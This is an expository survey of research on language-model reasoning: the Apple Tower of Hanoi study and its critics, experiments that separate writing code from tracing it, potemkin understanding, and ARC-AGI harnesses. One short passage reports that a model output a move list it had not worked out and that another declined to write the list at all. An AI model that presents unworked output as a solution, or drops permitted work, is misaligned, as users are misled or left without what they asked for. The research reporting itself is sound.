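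| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2^n − 1 | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n of each colour | (n + 1)^2 − 1 | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | 11 for three pairs | about 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, n blocks | roughly proportional to n | about 30 blocks |

Solution length alone did not determine whether a model succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which uses the same four puzzles, treats three properties as limits on what a model can learn: the length of the solution, the number of moves available at each point, and how local the effect of a move is.

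Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On the smallest ones, models without it did as well or better and used fewer tokens, and on the largest ones every model failed. The reasoning models reasoned more as the puzzles grew, but unexpectedly reasoned less as they approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini.

Shojaee and colleagues then added the recursive method to the prompt, in pseudocode much like the program above. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks, although following a method should take far less work than finding one. The blogger Sean Goedecke, who reviewed the same results, saw a gain of one disk for some models. An experiment with Checker Jumping had a similar result, and the researchers concluded that the models were weak at carrying out logical steps, not only at finding a strategy.

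The Hanoi experiment supports that conclusion better than the Checker Jumping one does. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a search for a solution that tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a model that follows it by hand may have to work through far more than 24 moves.

### Output limits and an impossible crossing

The most popular reply appeared within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiment's design caused the failures. Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

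One objection was that the longer answers could not fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and fits, but a list for 13 does not, and a list for 15 would need about 330,000. Shojaee and colleagues partly accepted this objection and dropped all towers of more than 12 disks from their revised version. But the list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake around the 40th or 50th of its 255 moves. Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a later Hanoi experiment in which no answer was cut off by the limit of 30,000 tokens.

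A model may also stop early without reaching any limit. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, repeated the Hanoi experiment in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). Chan reports that from nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, then gave the correct algorithm and a wrong list of moves that it had not worked out. Claude Opus 4 often declined to write the list at all. Chan called this good judgement on the models' part. It explains why the reasoning became shorter on large towers, but not why the models made errors at eight disks.

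Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. A boat with three seats cannot bring six or more pairs across under the rules, so Shojaee and colleagues had originally marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that had no solution. They removed those cases and pointed out that most of the models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen later disowned the comment as a serious piece of work. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him as having intended "obvious satire", and The Decoder reports that he called it a joke full of mistakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, harshly criticized people who kept sharing it, and called it an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Some of its token arithmetic was wrong at first. But Lawsen's intentions don't affect whether the river-crossing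 puzzle can be solved with six pairs.

### Asking for the program instead of the moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable percentages. Chan likewise noted that the models could write the algorithm in Python and explain how to solve the puzzle.

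These answers show that the models knew the procedure. They are weak evidence of anything more, because the Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming courses. Shojaee and colleagues said they did not allow tools partly because the solutions were probably in the training data, so a correct program would show nothing about how well a model reasons. In Maveli and colleagues' terms, writing the program was probably retrieval.

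In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accepted that models could sometimes solve the puzzles with code, and counted this as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as program code. But he compared a model that uses code to a student who complains about integrating by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands.

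The comparison, which Shojaee and colleagues also make, works for short problems. A student who understands integration will usually get through a ten-line exam question. A thousand-line question would mostly measure care and stamina, so a teacher interested in understanding would not set it. The better reasoning models solved the short versions of the Hanoi puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues also asked how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps. Yet coding agents already write strong chess engines, even though language models play far worse than those engines when choosing moves themselves.

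In his best-known rejoinder, Chan wrote that he almost certainly could not write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without a mistake and would write a script instead, and that by the Apple paper's logic he therefore lacked generalizable reasoning. Marcus replied that people built computers to do what people do unreliably, so a machine that makes human mistakes is a step backwards. He also argued, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, that people often fail because they lack memory, and that a system with gigabytes of memory should not have that excuse.

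The first answer sets a reasonable requirement for a product, since a payroll system that loses its place after 40 employees is useless even if it can explain payroll rules correctly. As a test of understanding, however, the same requirement would fail anyone who can explain the puzzle perfectly but makes a mistake at move 400. The point about memory is weaker, because most of those gigabytes store the network's settings and can't be used to track disks. A model without tools has to track the disks in the text it writes and in its internal processing of that text.

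### The arithmetic of small errors

Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely in a long enough list of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves, it gets all m moves right with probability p^m. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it gets all 1,023 moves for ten disks right with probability 0.999^1023, or about 36%.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 15 disks (32,767) |
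|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 4% |

In the middle row, success goes from nearly certain at five disks to practically impossible at fifteen, even though the model understands the puzzle equally well throughout. The drop looks like a collapse on a graph because each added disk doubles the length of the move list. A sudden fall to zero is therefore not, by itself, a sign that a model doesn't understand the procedure.

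A constant error rate does not fit Apple's results well either. If Claude's near-perfect score at five disks was 95%, each move was about 99.8% reliable, and at that rate Claude should have solved roughly two thirds of the eight-disk towers. It solved hardly any, so its moves must have become less reliable as the tower grew. Its first mistakes also suggest this. With ten disks, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with twelve it made a mistake before the 50th move, although the procedure is the same.

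Randomness did not cause the failures. Language models normally pick each token partly by chance, but when Shojaee and colleagues switched this off and repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles. It had solved 18.2% of them with the randomness on.

Chan's rerun suggests a better explanation for the results on the largest towers. A model that decides the job is too long and lists the moves without working them out step by step should make mistakes early.

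### A million moves without a mistake

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided the long list of moves by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few at a time and starting each new request from the position it had reached. They ran each size from three to ten disks ten times. The model still succeeded less often as the tower grew, and it was failing by about eight disks. This is further evidence that output limits don't fully explain the failures. Occasional slips might fully explain them, since an error rate of 1% per move leaves only an 8% chance of finishing eight disks.

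The same researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair began to struggle at four disks. In most runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth endlessly. These failures came from losing the plan, or never having one, rather than from slips.

A few months later Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and wrapped it in software that worked as follows:

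1. It gave the model the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. It asked for one move and the position that would result.
3. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong.
4. It repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and passed the winning position on to a fresh request.

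The strategy works for any even number of disks. A well-known rule of this kind alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. With such a rule, the next move depends only on the current position and the last move, so the model does not need a record of the thousands of earlier moves.

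The voting did the rest. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99.9% accuracy and a margin of three, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps. The chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves is then about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be less than 1 in 10^455. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and they mostly were. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, one step took 18 rounds to settle, but every move was correct.

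They also measured how often various models got a single move wrong when given the strategy and the current position. The error rate barely changed as they added disks, including for o3-mini, whose accuracy had collapsed in Apple's test. The models probably failed in 2025 because they had to keep track of where they were through one long answer.

GPT-4.1 mini chose all million moves, and no program solved the puzzle for it. But the surrounding software carried the position from one request to the next, threw out suspect replies and counted the votes, so the success belongs to the model and the software together. Meyerson and colleagues said explicitly that they had tested execution and not insight, which is why they supplied the strategy.

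### Knowing the procedure, carrying it out and discovering it

The models knew the procedure for Hanoi, as Chan and Lawsen said, but Apple's researchers were right that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not carry it out over many moves in one answer. Meyerson and colleagues got around that limit without using a better model. Neither result supports the broader claim that such models cannot reason, or shows that they can work out a procedure nobody has taught them.

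The 2025 scores are also out of date. Chan understood Marcus to require that any AGI reliably do arithmetic with 13-digit numbers and write out the solution to an eight-disk tower by hand. The best models in Mohsenvand's tests made no mistakes even on 20-digit products, which take 400 single-digit multiplications by the school method. Multiplying is a different task from moving disks, but the best models can now complete several hundred steps in a row.

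The Tower of Hanoi cannot test whether a model can discover a solution, because the solution is in many textbooks. River Crossing comes closer to testing this, and the 2025 evidence from it favours the sceptics. Chan noticed that the models did much better at three pairs when the prompt used the puzzle's usual names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Some gave a correct answer that their working had not reached, which suggests that they had memorised it. Chan considered this the strongest argument for the Apple paper.

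Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could carry out a long routine but often could not find a short, irregular solution. It reliably solved the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but it had great trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. With three seats no such routine works, and the solver has to search for a sequence that leaves nobody with the wrong agent.

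A short program can find that solution almost instantly, because five actors, five agents and a boat, each on one of two banks, make only 2,048 arrangements to search. A coding agent would need to state the rules correctly and recognise that a search will do, but it would not need to work out the crossing itself. Shojaee and colleagues allowed for something close to this in defending their ban on tools, writing that tools become valuable when the code for a problem is unknown and the model has to reason its way to it.

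## Experiments that separate writing a program from carrying it out

Apple's researchers and their critics disagreed about whether the models lacked a plan for the Tower of Hanoi or made mistakes while following one. Scoring the final list of moves cannot settle this, because either fault produces a wrong list. Other researchers ran experiments that keep the plan fixed and change how the system carries it out, or that score planning and execution separately. The first of these experiments date from 2021, when language models were only beginning to write working programs.

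### Early models that wrote programs but could not trace them

Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, gave Google's models short, beginner-level Python problems. The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of them. When the researchers showed the same model a correct program and an input and asked what the program would return, it answered correctly 16.4% of the time.

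Adding two examples of inputs with their outputs raised this to 28.8%. But the model did about as well, 28.6%, when it was given the examples and a description of the task without the code. It was evidently guessing from the examples and making little use of the program.

These figures overstate the gap between writing programs and predicting their outputs. The model had 80 attempts at writing each program, and Austin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The model had only one attempt at predicting each output. In a separate experiment on 50 problems, a single attempt at writing succeeded about 30% of the time, so the model was weak at writing programs as well as at predicting their outputs.

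Part of the difficulty was that the model had to answer at once. It can do only a fixed amount of computation before the first token of its answer, however many steps the program takes. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a model of the same size to write a trace first. A trace lists each line of code in the order it runs, with the values of the variables after it, so the model has to work out only one line at a time. One of their programs takes a number, sets a counter to 2, and doubles the number until the counter reaches zero. For the input 8, the trace shows the number going from 8 to 16 to 32 while the counter falls from 2 to 0.

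On simple artificial programs like this one, traces raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. On the human-written problems, they helped only with enough training data. After training on 374 problems, the tracing model got all the test inputs right for 5.1% of programs, compared with 10.3% for a model that answered directly. After training on many more traces, including traces of about 17,000 programs that a model had written, the tracing model reached 26.6%.

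Learning to trace programs did not make the model better at writing them. The best tracing model solved 54% of the programming problems, compared with 62% for the original.

### The same program, run by the model and by a computer

Models now write out their working as a matter of course, and many can also have a computer run their code. On algorithmic problems, a model that writes and runs code usually beats one that reasons in words, but this comparison changes two things at once. Code may be a better form in which to work out a solution, or the computer may simply make fewer mistakes. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two explanations by adding a middle route:

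1. The model reasons in words, without code, and gives an answer.
2. The model writes a Python program, works through it in its own text and gives an answer.
3. A computer runs the program from route 2, and its output is the answer.

The model does all the computing on routes 1 and 2, so any difference between their results comes from writing the solution as code. Routes 2 and 3 use the same program, so any difference between their results comes from what runs it.

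The 40 tasks were all algorithmic and included arithmetic, string matching, shortest paths and the travelling-salesman problem. Six models each attempted 1,113 problems three times, for a total of 20,034 comparisons. The models were Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which was among the strongest available in 2026.

| Tasks | Reasoning in words | Code traced by the model | Same code run by a computer |
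|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 tasks | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Basic arithmetic (3 tasks) | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Running time grows with the square of the input (16 tasks) | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast (6 tasks) | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |

Writing the solution as code made no measurable difference. Routes 1 and 2 were 0.15 percentage points apart, well within the range of chance, while running the code added 31.5 points.

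Tong and colleagues also compared routes 2 and 3 case by case. In 33.08% of cases the computer's answer was right and the model's was wrong, and in 1.61% it was the other way round. Suppose that the program gives the right answer with probability c, that the model gets the output of such a program wrong with probability e, and that it reaches the right answer despite a faulty program with probability r. The advantage of running the program is then

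c·e − (1 − c)·r.

In this experiment e was about 0.68, so a model that had just written a correct program got the program's output wrong about two times in three. With c at 0.488 and r at about 0.03, the difference is 0.331 − 0.016, or 31.5 points.

Some of that gap may come from the programs' use of code that other people wrote. The computer had five scientific libraries installed, including PuLP, which passes optimisation problems to a solver. A program that calls a solver can be short, but a model tracing it would have to reproduce the solver's search by hand. The gap was widest, at 53 points, on the NP-hard problems, where solvers are especially useful. Calling a solver, like using the asterisk in Python, is little evidence that the model knows the method.

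It is also unclear how closely the models followed their programs on route 2. Tong and colleagues point out that a model may partly ignore its code and answer directly from the question. If this happened often, the models would get similar scores on routes 1 and 2 because they were doing much the same thing on both.

All three routes scored zero on ten of the benchmark's tasks, including some sorting tasks. These models can surely write a sorting program, so the fault more likely lies in how the software presented the problems or read the answers. The ten tasks supplied only 106 of the 1,113 problems, though, and they cannot widen the gap because every route scored zero on them.

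Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only problems with checkable answers, and that their main experiment did not fully cover the strongest reasoning models. They tried two of these models on a subset of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 got 43% right in words, 41% by tracing its code and 54% when a computer ran it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53%, 73% and 78%, but its percentages rest on 330 answers in words, 158 by tracing and 138 by running, presumably because the software could not read the rest. They are therefore weak evidence that tracing almost matches real execution. Opus gave 174 correct answers in words, 116 by tracing and 107 by running.

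The Opus figures are too uneven to show how well the best models of 2026 trace programs, and developers have since released stronger models. But GPT-5.4's gap of about 13 points and the leading models' perfect scores on long multiplication in Mohsenvand's tests suggest that the difference between writing programs and carrying them out has shrunk.

### Supplying the plan and testing execution alone

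Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the test. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge the task required, and the sequence of words determined the steps.

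All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to reply with only the total, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had more than a 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns.

By the arithmetic that applied to the Tower of Hanoi, a model that gets each turn right with probability p has an even chance of completing

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

turns without a mistake. That is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so once accuracy is high, a small improvement allows a much longer run. This is the "illusion" of the title: a model that gains less than one point on a short test may be able to do tasks ten times as long. A limit of 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Since Qwen3-32B started out nearly perfect, its accuracy must have fallen along the way, and the researchers' turn-by-turn scores confirm this.

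To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model saw. They scored each turn only on whether the model added correctly to the previous total, so an old error did not count twice. Even with every earlier total corrected, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more wrong totals in the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. They propose that training teaches a model to continue text in the way it began, so it tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

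Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected. Reasoning models could also complete many more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, without room to write out its working, failed at four steps. Its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

Sinha and colleagues present these results as an answer to the Apple paper. They argue that the models tested there knew the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before failing. The running totals do show that a model can fail at a long task even when it has both the plan and the knowledge. However, self-conditioning explains little of Apple's data. One mistake was enough to fail an answer, and self-conditioning cannot cause the first mistake in a list, because there are no earlier mistakes to influence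 the model.

### Checking code without running it

Poor tracing also matters when a model checks its own programs. In CodeSIM, a 2025 system for programming problems, the model checked its plans and looked for bugs in its code by tracing both in text. Lee and Huang (2026) write in *SolidCoder* that such traces often describe what the program should do instead of what it does. In their example, a program should rotate the list [1, 2, 3] one place to the right, which gives [3, 1, 2]. The faulty program returned [2, 3, 1], but the model's trace ended with the correct list, and the model concluded that the program had passed.

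Lee and Huang built SolidCoder, a system that runs the code. A test needs a correct output to compare with, and nobody has one for a new problem. SolidCoder therefore has the model write checks on properties of the output, for example that it is as long as the input or contains the same items. Such checks catch only some errors, and the wrongly rotated list would pass both.

On 165 competition problems, GPT-4o solved 77.0% with SolidCoder and 72.7% with CodeSIM. Lee and Huang then removed SolidCoder's parts one at a time:

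| Part removed | Problems solved | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – |
| Listing awkward inputs, such as an empty list, before planning | 53.3% | 23.7 |
| A preliminary check in which the model traces its code | 64.0% | 13.0 |
| Checks on properties of the output | 65.4% | 11.6 |
| Running the code | 69.1% | 7.9 |
| Keeping failed tests and repeating them after each change | 70.3% | 6.7 |

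Running the code helped, but planning for awkward inputs helped three times as much. This suggests that GPT-4o's main weakness on these problems was overlooking cases, not tracing the program wrongly. Removing the model's own trace also hurt performance more than removing real execution did, which fits badly with the paper's slogan, "don't imagine—execute". The trace may still be useful as a first check even if it is too unreliable to be the final verdict.

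### Stating a concept and applying it

A similar gap appears outside programming. People often judge understanding by a single question. For example, a teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku well assumes that the pupil could recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this a keystone question. The models they tested often answered such a question correctly but then misapplied the concept.

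The potemkin rate measures how often a model misapplies concepts that it has explained correctly. If a model defines 90 out of 100 concepts correctly and misapplies 36 of those 90, its rate is 40%, before any adjustment for lucky guesses. The rate leaves out the ten concepts the model could not define, because failing to apply them would be ordinary ignorance.

A model can have a high rate and still understand the concept. To decide whether a poem is a haiku, for example, it has to count syllables, and it may miscount them even though it knows there should be seventeen. That is a failure of execution, like a slip in a running total. The rate should also be compared with the rate for people who gave equally good definitions, since people too can state a rule correctly and fail to apply it, as Ryle's chess pupil did.

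Despite these objections, a model's correct definition is still poor evidence that it will apply the concept correctly, whatever causes the errors. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine widely used benchmarks, because a test designed for people may rely on a link between defining a concept and applying it that does not hold for models.

### Tasks that do not fit a program

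Every task that Tong and colleagues used had a known procedure. Given a mixed set of problems, a system also has to recognise which ones are suited to a program and state those in a form the computer can use.

*AlgoPilot* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model could reason in words, write ordinary code, or write input for a constraint solver, a planner or an optimiser. One copy was trained to choose the method. Other copies, each trained for one method, outlined the problem in the form that method needs. An unmodified copy then wrote the solution.

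| Who chose the method | Without an outline | With an outline |
|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model | 36.1% | 45.3% |
| The trained chooser | 45.7% | 72.9% |
| The researchers, picking whatever had worked best | 55.5% | 84.5% |

The scores are averages over five kinds of problem, 2,220 problems in all. The model solved little more than half of the problems without an outline, even with the best method chosen for it. It failed largely because it stated the problems badly. The improvement was greatest on planning problems, where the unmodified model scored zero and the full system scored 91.5%.

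Telling a model to use a suitable tool can make its results worse. On logic problems with many constraints, Qwen3-8B got 71.5% right when it chose its own method and 27.9% when Hao and colleagues told it to use a constraint solver. GLM-5, a far larger model, dropped from 82.9% to 55.3%. Writing a program for a solver introduces new errors. When Qwen3-Coder-Next failed on these problems, the cause was usually a crash, often because its program used a term it had not imported from the solver's library.

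In the paper, GLM-5's score on questions about family relationships, films and the like fell from 55.4% to 29.6% when the prompt asked it to choose an approach first. The drop came from the scoring and is not evidence that code harms everyday reasoning. The model put 71% of its replies in a block of code, which the scoring software did not run. Its plain-text replies were right 84% of the time.

The trained system generalized to new kinds of problems less well than its average score suggests. On 432 problems from ten areas left out of training, it scored 73.3%, compared with 66.2% for the unmodified model when prompted to choose an approach first. But 36 of these were planning problems, on which the unmodified model again scored zero. On the other 396, the unmodified model scored slightly higher, at about 72% compared with 71%.

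Weir, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Program Generation, Emulation, and Search*, tried to extend programs to softer tasks, such as recognising emotions and judging social situations. Their method, CoGEX, has a model write a Python program in which some functions have a name but no code. A computer could not run such a program, so the model writes out what it would return. In one question, Casey gives Jesse money to go to the cinema, and the model must say whether Casey is thankful, greedy or giving. The program identifies the key elements, analyses the context and calls a function named "determine_likely_answer". All the difficulty of the task is in that last function, which the program leaves the model to work out.

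The researchers trained versions of Llama 2, an open model, in this way and searched for the program that worked best on each task. Across nine tasks, the larger version averaged 66.1%, compared with 59.5% for a model trained on the same instructions in ordinary language. The biggest gain was in adding large numbers, from 44.5% to 63.9%. On two tests of common sense, the gain was only about two points.

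Weir and colleagues also replaced the programs with plans in plain English. The plans worked as well as code for judging grammar, sentiment and emotion, but much worse for sums, arithmetic word problems and keeping track of a flipped coin. So code helped mainly on tasks that had a procedure to write down.

Even then the model did not always follow the program. In one case a coin started heads up and two people each flipped it over. The model correctly answered that the coin ended heads up, but it wrongly recorded the coin as heads up after the first flip. Weir and colleagues accept that a real interpreter may be better where a precise program is possible.

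### Finding the faulty step and dividing the credit

Experiments like these can show which step fails. If the answers improve when a computer runs the same program, the model was making mistakes when it traced the program itself. If adding an outline improves the answers while the method stays the same, the model was stating the problem badly.

These experiments cannot show whether the model or the whole system should get credit for the task. In a third of Tong and colleagues' cases, the model wrote a program that gave the right answer but got the wrong answer when it worked the problem out itself. People can accept every number in the study and still disagree about whether these cases count as successes, which depends on what they want to know.

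The gains also can't be divided neatly among the parts. Lee and Huang describe the contributions of SolidCoder's parts as nearly additive, but the five losses in their test add up to 62.9 points, while the complete system is only 34.6 points better than GPT-4o alone. In AlgoPilot, the outline alone adds 9.2 points and the trained chooser alone adds 9.6, but together they add 36.8. About 18 of those points appear only when both parts are present, so they can't be attributed to either part alone.

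## ARC-AGI: unfamiliar puzzles solved by writing programs

A language model that writes a chess engine or a Tower of Hanoi solver can draw on published descriptions of either. Testing whether it can work out a procedure itself requires tasks that nobody has described. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of such tasks in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, along with a definition of intelligence that explains their design.

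### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can build the skill into a system, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or produce it with training data. OpenAI Five, for example, learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat the world champions. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days. Chollet thought that people who call a chess program intelligent confuse the program, which has only skill at chess, with the process of writing it, which required intelligence.

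He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. His formal version measures information by the length of programs. For each task, it takes the shortest program that solves the task and compares three quantities with it:

- generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that even a perfect solution to the training situations would leave open;
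- priors, the share that the system already had before training;
- experience, the amount of relevant information it took in while learning.

Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the system's score, and its intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks. If two systems with negligible priors reach the same skill at the same task, and one needed ten times as much experience, it gets a tenth of the credit. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet's puzzles are a practical substitute.

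### A small puzzle

The puzzles were first called ARC, for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and later ARC-AGI. Each shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Having so few examples limits the solver's experience of each rule. To limit the role of prior knowledge, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which even young children have, such as counting, simple geometry and the fact that objects are solid. Each puzzle also has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

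Here is a simplified example, with digits for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

. 4 .      . . .     . . .      . . .     . 2 .
. . .  ->  . . .     7 . .  ->  . . .     . . .  ->  ?
. . .      . 4 .     . . .      7 . .     . 6 .
```

In both examples, the coloured cell falls to the bottom. Turning the grid upside down would also fit the first example, but not the second, where it would have left the 7 in the middle row. In the test grid, the 6 is already at the bottom, so the 2 should land on top of it. Neither example shows two coloured cells in one column, but people know that solid things do not pass through each other.

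The rule can also be a program, with 0 for an empty cell:

```
def solve(grid):
    columns = []
    for column in zip(*grid):
        coloured = [c for c in column if c != 0]
        empty = [0] * (len(column) - len(coloured))
        columns.append(empty + coloured)
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
```

A different program, which moves every coloured cell down two rows or as far as the edge, also fits both examples. On the test grid, it would put the 2 on the same square as the 6. A program that fits the examples is a hypothesis about the rule and may still be wrong.

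### Thousands of programs per puzzle

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used this idea with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. Asked for the answer grid directly, GPT-4o solved about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles. Greenblatt asked it for programs instead:

1. He showed the model each puzzle as an image and as text, with worked examples of how to reason about other puzzles, and asked for a Python program that carried out the rule.
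2. He collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle and ran them on the example grids.
3. He gave the model some of its most promising failures, showed it how their output differed from the correct grids, and collected about 3,000 revisions.
4. He kept the programs that fitted the examples, ran them on the test grid and submitted the most common answers.

This method solved 50% of the public evaluation puzzles. It works because the examples allow a computer to discard wrong programs cheaply. If a single attempt is right with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 8,000 is right is

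1 − (1 − q)^8000.

A model that writes a correct program once in 2,000 attempts on average has about a 98% chance of producing at least one in 8,000 attempts. If it succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is under 8%.

Chollet called this the most promising line of work on ARC so far. He considered it an example of neurosymbolic AI because a neural network guided a search through programs, an approach he had been recommending. He credited the score to the combination of model and search, and did not think it showed that a language model alone could handle unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-4o proposed programs, while Greenblatt's software ran them and picked the answers. Still, the model contributed much more than random guesses, because there are so many possible programs that a blind search would almost never find a correct one of more than trivial length in 8,000 attempts.

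Models soon needed less help of this kind. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which wrote out its reasoning and then the answer grid, scored 75.7% on hidden ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing. Chollet suggested that o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language and carrying them out in its own text. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list kept by the foundation that runs the tests, shows GPT-6.2 scoring 98.5% on these original puzzles and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder 2025 set in the same format.

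### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with 135 small hand-made games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has up to seven actions, but gets no rules, no goal and no list of objects. A typical public game has six to ten levels, and later levels add new mechanisms.

The score, relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions a system uses on each level with the number that people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Matching that baseline on every level is hard for one person, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3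 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

Counting actions follows from Chollet's definition, because each action gives the player a little more experience of the game. The score does not include computation between actions, so a system that has written the rules of a game as a program can try a million moves inside the program and be scored only on the moves it then makes in the game.

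At first, even the best models could hardly play. The top score at launch was 0.51%, and in the spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of these two models and found three common failures:

- The models noticed what an action did but did not turn it into a rule for the whole game. In one game, Opus saw that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should do one before the other to copy a pattern.
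- They mistook the game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as the arcade game Breakout.
- They completed a level without understanding why. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, with a wrong theory of what clicking did. The theory then became an obstacle on the second level.

When the models failed, Opus tended to settle early on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among many others but did not act on it.

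### Schema: the rules of a game as a program

Four months after the launch, a harness called Schema brought scores on the public games close to 100%. Its launch post, Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, compares the method to physics, because the model has to propose laws and test them. The harness supports four operations:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current state of the game and an action, and predicts what the grid will look like next.
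2. The harness runs the program on every action recorded so far and lists each case where the prediction was wrong. The model revises the program until it fits the whole history.
3. The model sets a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a position where it can test an idea. A search routine then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the target inside the program.
4. The harness plays the sequence in the real game, one action at a time. When the result differs from the prediction, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

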